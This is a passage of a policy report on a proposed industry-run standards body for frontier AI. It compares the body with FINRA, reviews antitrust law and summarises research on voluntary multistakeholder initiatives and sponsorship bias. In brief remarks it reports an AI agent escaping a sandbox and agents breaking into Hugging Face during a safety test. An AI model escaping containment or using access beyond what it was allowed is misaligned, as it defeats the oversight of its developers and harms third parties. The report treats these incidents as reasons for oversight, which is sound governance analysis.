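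When FINRA's investigators find a breach, they can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. These appeals also help keep FINRA's powers lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not constitutionally exercise that much power unsupervised.

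Even with all these powers, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG has an interest in the matter because it advises firms involved in securities litigation, but it used public records that others could check. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

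Some invented figures illustrate Bennett's point. Suppose that compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and that a firm that ignores the rules has a 20% chance of a fine in any year. The average fine would have to exceed $50 million ($10 million / 0.2) before ignoring the rules cost more than complying. For AI, the fine would have to be much larger, because a safety test that delayed a leading model by a month could cost the developer far more than $10 million in sales. The power to stop a release would work much better than fines, but the Authority could acquire it only by contract or by law.

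The table compares FINRA with what is publicly known of the AI plan.

| Feature | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Fees from member firms | Open; Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry |
| Membership | Required by law | No legal requirement; terms open |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Lacks one |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Open |
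| Approval of rules | The SEC, after public comment | No government approval; any internal procedure is open |
| Checking compliance | FINRA's own examiners | Plans to qualify outside auditors; its own role in testing is open |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Open |
| Outside appeal | The SEC, then the courts | No government body to appeal to; other arrangements open |

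Under the plan, as with FINRA, the industry would pay for experts to write and apply its rules. FINRA's members obey mainly because it has a supervisor and they have a legal duty to join. The plan includes neither, so the Authority would have to rely on reputation, contracts between its members, or customers and insurers refusing to deal with developers it had not approved.

### The Council on Foreign Relations proposals

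Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their advice on 23 July, while the federal version still looked likely. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Duffy works on technology policy at the Council. They considered FINRA's structure a reasonable starting point but thought that trust in the result would depend on the design.

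They would divide the work into three parts, each funded differently. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would then evaluate the models. For example, they suggest pairing the security researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, with a rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

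This division addresses the usual argument for industry funding. Hassabis wanted companies to pay because large-scale tests need expensive computing and highly paid specialists, but writing a specification needs far less of both. The Health Effects Institute runs its whole research programme on about $13 million a year, so a few foundations could probably afford a staff to write AI standards. Finding evaluators without industry ties would be harder. The Center for Democracy & Technology, for instance, has long accepted donations from technology companies.

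The Council paper also calls for each company to commit funding and access to its models together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. Access would include unreleased models that the company uses internally. Today a company decides for each release what outside testers may see, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A review that began only when a model was ready for sale could have missed OpenAI's sandbox escape, and the AI Security Institute warns that risks are now appearing during development.

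Because some findings would be dangerous to publish, the plan has three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company concerned, and classified details of the most dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's members have suggested a similar division for biological tests, but with the companies deciding what to withhold. Under the plan, a small group of officials with security clearances would handle the classified material, and the government could tell the testers about threats without writing the tests. These arrangements are meant to be in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to widen secrecy when nobody has defined its limits.

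The proposal also acknowledges that the science of testing AI models is immature. A model can change after it passes a test, and developers can exhaust a benchmark within months. The proposal therefore calls for certifying a company's process and its continuous monitoring, and for describing early results as provisional. Certifying a model as safe would be more satisfying but less honest.

The Council paper's last proposal is to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations from the beginning, and to protect money for studying effects on privacy and other rights. It predicts that the public will distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's proposal included board seats for technical experts and open-source developers but mentioned none for consumers, workers or rights groups. A computer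 security expert may be independent of Google and still not know what a union would want to find out.

The authors doubt that the companies can convene the body themselves. They propose that a small coalition of research, civil-society and measurement organisations design it with the companies and the government. But the three companies' own working group is already discussing the body's tasks and leaders, and no outside group is yet known to have a vote. The nanotechnology Council apparently began the same way.

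### The case for starting now

The companies can reasonably argue that they asked for federal oversight, the better option, and could not get it. The administration's order stalled, and Congress was moving slowly before the November elections. Senior officials had met almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), but had not created a regulator. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test.

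A private body could also develop tests for a public one to use. Regulators find it easier to adopt a test that engineers have already tried than to invent one, and Hassabis planned the voluntary stage partly as a trial. If the Authority spent a year finding out which tests predict real misuse, a later law could make those tests compulsory.

*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues instead that AI companies need independent standard-setters and auditors more than they need a regulator under White House control. The turnover at the Commerce Department's testing centre gives this some support. But Gadinis is defending independence, and a body that answers to three AI companies would be under commercial rather than political influence.

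Voluntary standards may also be the most that is available. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the September accord as a route to self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Kahn, who is more sceptical of self-regulation, concluded that a FINRA for AI might be the closest thing to a regulator that the current administration would accept. But Kahn was writing about a version under the SEC, and the companies are now planning something weaker.

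The strength of this case depends on whether compulsory rules follow. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now directs safety research at the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical argument for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Hassabis had described such a transition, though he gave no date. The Authority can't promise one because, without government involvement, it has no way to make its standards compulsory.

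### Critics and excluded competitors

Many critics object to self-regulation in any form. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, said it was "not viable" because conflicts of interest were inevitable and most technology vendors lacked the capacity for it. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, described Hassabis's proposal as a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that intended to race ahead regardless of the harm. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reports. These are mostly general judgements, and FINRA's record supports them better than anything the critics offered.

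Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused its dominant American competitors of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they would protect.

Gomez has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but it is reasonable. Suppose a standard required outside tests costing $5 million for every new frontier model. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the tests, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. A requirement that the three founders would hardly notice could keep a smaller competitor out of the market, even if all three believed the tests were necessary. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would help most small companies, but the Authority would decide where the frontier began.

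Covering open-weight developers would let competitors set their costs, but leaving them out would exempt models that cannot be withdrawn once released. Giving these developers votes on the threshold would help with both problems, and Hassabis had proposed seats for them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem.

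Meta's Zuckerberg opposed the supervised version, and the companies then planned an unsupervised one that may not assess Meta at first. Meta has signed the White House accord on audits, so it may end up using auditors certified by its competitors. Foreign developers would be even harder to govern. Kahn notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a voluntary American body would have no power over Moonshot. Even compulsory American rules would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

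### Why antitrust law matters

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply this more lenient test to shared safety standards, because customers benefit when products are safer and easier to compare.

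Companies can still use standards to injure a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in buildings. The association's fire-safety code influenced laws across the country, so the vote threatened to keep plastic out of much of the market. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel companies' efforts did not qualify for the immunity that protects ordinary lobbying. If the Authority's founders set a threshold or an auditing rule that mainly hurt Cohere or open-weight developers, they could face a similar claim.

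A joint slowdown would be much riskier. If three companies agree to delay new models, customers get fewer products than they would under competition, which looks like a limit on output. A safety motive might not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

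On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slower AI development by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown six days earlier, and the other three had supported the idea. Plaintiffs usually need more than similar public statements to prove that competitors agreed to something. An Authority with members, minutes and a written plan for a slowdown would make an agreement easy to prove, and the companies would then have to defend its purpose and effects.

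Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different part of the plan. Existing law probably lets engineers agree on how to test whether models help with biological weapons, or on what an incident report should contain. A waiver would matter for agreements on when to release models or how fast to develop them.

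*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a precedent for such guidance in a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can learn from guidance what the agencies will tolerate, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. An exemption passed by Congress could have, but it would also remove a protection for excluded competitors, who may have few other ways to challenge the Authority.

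FINRA's members avoid this antitrust problem largely because the government supervises FINRA. Courts have held that securities law partly displaces antitrust law where the SEC actively oversees a self-regulatory organisation, but this protection can disappear where it does not. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without giving the dealer a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court held that the Exchange had broken antitrust law. By starting without a government supervisor, the AI companies would lack both this legal protection and a source of public trust.

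The companies could regain a little of that legal protection by admitting outsiders. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 lets qualifying standards bodies limit the antitrust damages they might owe and requires courts to weigh the benefits of their standards. To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. The Act protects the organisation but not the participating companies, and it would not cover a slowdown. Still, it gives the companies a legal reason to offer votes to the competitors and public-interest groups now outside the plan, because a board made up only of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have great difficulty meeting the balance requirement.

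## What studies of many forums have found

Researchers have compared dozens of voluntary schemes, many with critics of industry on their boards, and found weak enforcement in most of them. Giving outsiders votes, as American law encourages standards bodies to do, does not guarantee that they will change anything. Researchers have paid much less attention to who funds these schemes.

### Eleven nanotechnology schemes

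Abbott and colleagues reviewed eleven soft-law schemes for nanotechnology that were running in 2012 or had recently ended. Governments ran some of them, and companies, campaign groups or mixed partnerships ran the others. The reviewers divided the work of such a scheme into five steps: getting an issue onto the agenda, agreeing norms, helping firms to apply them, monitoring what firms do, and enforcing the norms. All eleven schemes had got an issue onto the agenda and several had written norms, but few did much to help firms apply them, and none seriously tried to monitor firms or enforce the norms.

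Many of the commitments were also shallow. The European Union's code of conduct for nanotechnology research, for example, asks that the research be safe, ethical and comprehensible to the public. An inspector could not tell from those words whether a laboratory had broken the code.

The review groups the schemes by who ran them and does not compare them by source of money, but it describes one publicly funded scheme that still struggled to get firms to cooperate. The EPA ran this voluntary reporting programme from January 2008 to December 2009. The Natural Resources Defense Council had opposed this kind of scheme in 2005. Thirty-one companies sent in existing information on 132 nanomaterials, but only four companies joined the part that involved developing new data. About 90% of the nanoscale materials probably on sale in the United States went unreported. Many companies apparently saw little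 benefit in taking part and feared attracting attention from regulators, activists and the press.

The Responsible NanoCode, a British code of conduct, refused money from anyone involved in commercial nanotechnology, to avoid conflicts of interest. The industry still helped to write the code through a trade association that was one of its four founders. Public and charitable funding then shrank in the recession, and the code languished for lack of money and a central organisation.

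The nanotechnology Council had the opposite problem with its GoodNanoGuide. Its director, Kulinowski, told a conference that one of its strengths was industry's engagement "at both intellectual and financial levels", but also listed reliance on industry funds as a weakness because it "reduces credibility for some stakeholders". The two cases suggest that a forum may have to give up some credibility to survive, though a recession is a hard time to test whether a code can survive without industry's money.

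Abbott and colleagues worked from public documents and presentations and did not measure whether any workplace became safer. Monitoring was weak in all eleven schemes, regardless of who funded them, so comparing the schemes can't show why it was so weak.

### Who sits on the boards of 45 initiatives

*The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, covers 45 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, on subjects from palm oil to internet freedom. MSI Integrity is a non-profit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Two researchers separately recorded what each initiative published about its rules on its website, and a third resolved the differences. The initiatives could then comment, and ten sent corrections or clarifications.

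| Feature | Initiatives with it |
|---|---|
| Affected people on the main decision-making body | 6 of 44 |
| Civil society is the largest group on that body | 18 of 43 |
| Industry is the largest group on that body | 16 of 43 |
| Equal numbers from industry and civil society | 7 of 43 |
| Outside audits or assessments of members | 38 of 45 |
| Published reports on members' compliance | 15 of 45 |
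| Power to penalise members | 35 of 45 |
| Complaints procedure for individuals or communities | 18 of 45 |

Civil society was the largest group slightly more often than industry was, although critics often describe these bodies as dominated by companies. But boards with an industry majority tended to be more lopsided. At three initiatives, including the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, industry had at least four times as many representatives as any other group. The civil-society category could also include people from universities or non-profits with no connection to the communities concerned. Workers, small farmers and local residents had seats at only six initiatives and a majority at none.

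Most of the initiatives could punish a member, but only a third required public reports on what their checks had found. An outsider usually couldn't tell whether an initiative was lenient or its members were well behaved.

The database describes the forums' written rules, which may differ from their practice. A forum can promise audits on its website but rarely carry them out, and a board with few civil-society members may still listen to them. The researchers collected data on boards, audits, penalties and complaints, but not on funding.

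### Whether 40 initiatives protected anyone

Three years later, MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) judged 40 such initiatives much more harshly. It drew on ten years of work, including interviews with hundreds of people and a review of more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' procedures. It concluded that such initiatives had failed as a way to protect people from abuse, hold companies to account or compensate victims.

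Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives among the 40, only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed deadline. MSI Integrity also read the monitoring procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives. None dealt with all the difficulties people face when reporting abuse, such as reprisals or an auditor who doesn't speak their language. Twenty-seven of the 40 had a complaints procedure, but only three of those 27 had to consult the victim when choosing a remedy. Five of the 20 oldest had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect.

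These bodies did little for the public even though many of their directors came from civil society. MSI Integrity argues that this is because those directors have less money and staff than the companies, often disagree with one another, and need companies' support for any major reform. On a board of six company directors and six others, the others need at least one company vote to pass a reform by majority, and all six if the board works by consensus. Directors who are content with the existing rules don't need to pass anything. This plausibly explains how companies can keep control without holding a majority or threatening to withdraw funding.

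MSI Integrity's *Influence* reports that some outsiders believe narrowly focused initiatives crowd out or obscure wider problems in an industry.

MSI Integrity did not compare companies in the initiatives with similar companies outside them, so it can't say what would have happened without the initiatives. Much of its argument relies on a lack of evidence that the initiatives work, but an initiative may have effects it has never measured. MSI Integrity also blames the initiatives' failure on the corporate form itself, which its data on audits and complaints don't establish. It was about to start promoting businesses that workers and communities own and run. Grants from the Open Society Foundations and the Hewlett Foundation helped pay for the study.

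The sample also differs from most of the forums in earlier sections. MSI Integrity studied bodies that set standards and left out forums for learning or dialogue. It considers multistakeholder bodies good at learning, building trust and experimenting. Its criticism therefore has little bearing on the nanotechnology Council's database or the Partnership on AI's case studies, but is far more relevant to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

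### What the initiatives' defenders replied

In *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, the fullest defence of these initiatives comes from Bennett Freeman, who has helped to found or govern four of them. Freeman argues that they were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and that they got companies and campaigners who had never met to agree on a first set of rules. Their successes are also hard to count, because it is hard to record the abuses they prevented.

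Freeman maintains that all four have "highly developed accountability mechanisms". But one of them, the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, had no check on its members beyond their own reports, according to MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center. Freeman concedes that the Voluntary Principles' transparency and accountability to outsiders have been inadequate, and that the Fair Labor Association suffers from having no trade unions on its board. These admissions carry some weight because Freeman has every reason to defend both bodies.

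ISEAL, whose members run sustainability standards, replied in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* that standards had prevented some of the worst practices, raised small farmers' profits and conserved tree cover. It pointed to a website with more than 700 studies of such standards and similar schemes. The number of studies doesn't show what they found, and MSI Integrity had already described the research on farming and forestry as mixed and inconclusive. ISEAL accepts that standards alone can achieve only so much on human rights. It also thinks that MSI Integrity paid too little attention to differences between initiatives. That criticism is fair, since the 40 initiatives range from bodies that certify farms to one that asks companies to report on themselves.

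The Ethical Trading Initiative, one of the 40 forums studied, noted that the multistakeholder label covers very different organisations, but it acknowledged many of the problems and welcomed the scrutiny.

Both sides want public regulation and think these bodies are useful for learning, which is more agreement than the report's title suggests. They disagree mainly about whether a weak initiative is better than none. That depends on whether it delays a law or helps bring one about, and neither side offers a comparison that could show which it does.

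### How sponsors affect research findings

The best evidence on sponsors comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. So if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

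Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so these checks did not explain the difference. However, conclusions in sponsored studies were less likely to match the studies' own results, with a ratio of 0.83. This finding should particularly worry a forum, because guidance consists largely of conclusions drawn from other people's results.

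The ratios from drug trials cannot be applied directly to forums. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product, and a favourable result can be worth billions. A forum has several sponsors, often competitors, and seldom judges any one sponsor's product. Companies may also choose to test drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Finally, a trial has a measurable result, but nobody can say how strict a forum's guidance on labelling synthetic video would have been if someone else had paid for it.

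In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed medical guidelines, advisory committee reports and other articles of advice, which are closer to a forum's work. Advice was 1.26 times as likely to favour a product when its authors had financial conflicts of interest. The ratio was the same for guidelines alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so chance could explain the difference. The review measured authors' own ties, not the funding of the organisation that published the advice. The two can differ, since an expert with no such ties can write for an industry-funded forum and a consultant to industry can sit on a government committee.

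Research on technology companies has mostly established how common their funding is. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked for the funding sources of computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that most of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies at some time. They did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. The examples that Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected show how a company can steer research, but they do not provide an average effect that could be applied to a forum.

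### Why groups refuse, join or leave

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic study of co-optation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and promoted better farming, won the support of powerful local farm groups by bringing them into its work. Those groups then shifted its farming and land policies toward their own interests. Selznick distinguished this real sharing of power from formal co-optation, in which newcomers share public responsibility for decisions but have little say in them.

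Selznick studied a single public agency, but the distinction suggests a reason for a group to build strength before joining a forum. The farm interests got real influence because they could have seriously damaged the agency. A campaign group without such leverage can expect the formal kind, lending its name and getting little in return.

An activist group's beliefs matter as well as its leverage. In *Ideologically motivated activism*, den Hond and de Bakker (2007) distinguish reformist groups, which think companies can be part of the solution, from radical groups, which do not, and expect the two to choose different tactics. They did not test this theory on a sample of groups, but it fits the different choices that Environmental Defense and ETC Group made about working with DuPont.

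The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, helped to negotiate the Global Network Initiative but later left for reasons unrelated to the forum's funding. The initiative started in 2008 as a body in which companies, rights groups, investors and academics deal with government demands for censorship and surveillance. By 2013 its corporate members included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, which discussed their systems with the other members in confidence and let auditors examine their policies.

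Leaked documents about the US National Security Agency undermined this arrangement in 2013. In its resignation letter that October, EFF (2013) said it had lost confidence that the companies could speak freely, because they could not discuss the secret orders they had received from the US government. It could therefore no longer sign joint statements that relied on what the companies had said about the security of their products. It also doubted that even an independent audit would uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly created.

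The letter does not mention the Initiative's funding. Companies had been helping to pay for it since EFF joined, so money can't explain the timing. But the risk of lending its name, which a group weighs before joining, had risen sharply because EFF might be endorsing a statement that the companies knew to be false and could not correct.

EFF gave initiatives like this one much of the credit for companies' greater awareness of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many companies now published transparency reports. It planned to keep working with companies, but under its own name and "with our own provisos". Access Now, by contrast, left the Partnership on AI because it doubted that the Partnership had changed the companies at all.

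A second member, a university centre rather than a civil-society group in the strict sense, left the Initiative in 2016, partly over money. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, complained that the Initiative had too few resources and staff. Their complaint concerned the amount of money, not its source. They also wanted a credible system for evaluating companies, and thought the board was admitting telecommunications companies too early.

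MSI Integrity reports that groups have left initiatives because of inaction, ineffectiveness and the resources membership takes. It does not list industry funding as a reason. But people who object strongly to industry funding probably never join, so a study of departures will miss them. The three environmental groups that declined to join the nanotechnology Council in 2004 are known only because a reporter asked. Nobody keeps a database of refusals, so researchers can't tell how often money is the deciding reason.

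### Participation and funding in AI governance

*Soft law 2.0*, from a research programme at Arizona State University, summarises the largest survey of voluntary AI governance, which reviewed 634 AI soft-law programmes published by the end of 2019. About 79% were statements of principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 2.5% were certification or voluntary programmes. Companies led or helped to lead about 55% of the American programmes and 30% of the European ones. The summary doesn't break the programmes down by who funded them, so it can't show whether industry-funded programmes were weaker.

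For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the Partnership on AI, to find out why the documents recommend consulting the people AI systems affect. The reasons included shifting power towards those people, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies consulted outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law.

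The gap between guidance and practice should worry forums whose main product is guidance. Most of the documents came from governments, international bodies and other organisations, so the gap is not specific to industry-funded forums. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through a paid survey platform and the interviewees had volunteered. The study also covers how companies design products, so it does not show how they behave in a forum.

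Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier review of 80 academic articles about software projects that involved outsiders. Most of the projects gave the outsiders no power over the main goals. Academic researchers have less commercial reason than companies to keep control, so consulting people without sharing decisions evidently does not depend on industry money.

Industry also pays for some of the research on AI governance. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, along with three webinars, three opinion articles and a workshop to spread its findings. Two of the ten people on its advisory group worked for Microsoft, and none represented a campaign group. The report discloses all this and says that its authors have no conflicts of interest. Disclosure alerts readers to possible bias, but they still can't tell whether the report would have been different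 with another funder.

### Separating money from control

No known study has separated the effect of industry funding on a forum from the effects of board control, secrecy and weak enforcement. This is difficult mainly because companies that pay for a forum often also run it, keep its discussions private and avoid giving it power over themselves. If every industry-funded forum in a sample has a company-run board, statistics cannot distinguish the effect of funding from that of board control. There are also few forums to compare, and they work on different technologies.

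One solution is to study the same forum before and after a change in its funding, while its rules stay the same. Researchers could do this with the Partnership on AI, where companies' share of income fell sharply in 2025 but the rule on equal board seats remained, and with the Health Effects Institute, whose main grant from the EPA halved in the same period. They could give publications from before and after the change to readers who don't know the dates, and ask them to mark those that criticise a practice of the funders.

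Researchers would also need a comparison forum with steady funding, because news events can change every forum's agenda at once. Suppose the share of critical publications rose from 20% to 35% at the forum with new funders, and from 20% to 30% at the comparison forum. The best estimate of the effect of the new funding would be 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. This estimate would be very rough for a forum that publishes only 20 documents a year. Work that began under the old funders would also keep appearing for a year or two.

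An experiment could test more directly how industry funding affects willingness to join. Researchers would describe imaginary forums to people who decide whether their civil-society groups join them. The descriptions would randomly vary four features, giving 16 possible forums: whether industry or a foundation pays, whether outside groups have votes, whether discussions are public, and whether the forum can punish members. Because the other three features would be balanced on average, the difference in how often people agreed to join industry-funded and foundation-funded forums would measure the effect of the funding source alone.

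If 200 people each judged eight descriptions, they would give 1,600 answers, about half for each kind of funder. If they accepted industry money 30% of the time and foundation money 45% of the time, the effect would be 15 points, with a standard error of at least 2.4 points. The same answers would show whether giving outsiders votes makes industry money more acceptable, which matters to any forum that can't find other funders.

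People may answer differently when their own organisation's reputation could be affected, so researchers would need to check the results against real invitations. Forums could help by recording every group they invite, its answer and its reasons.
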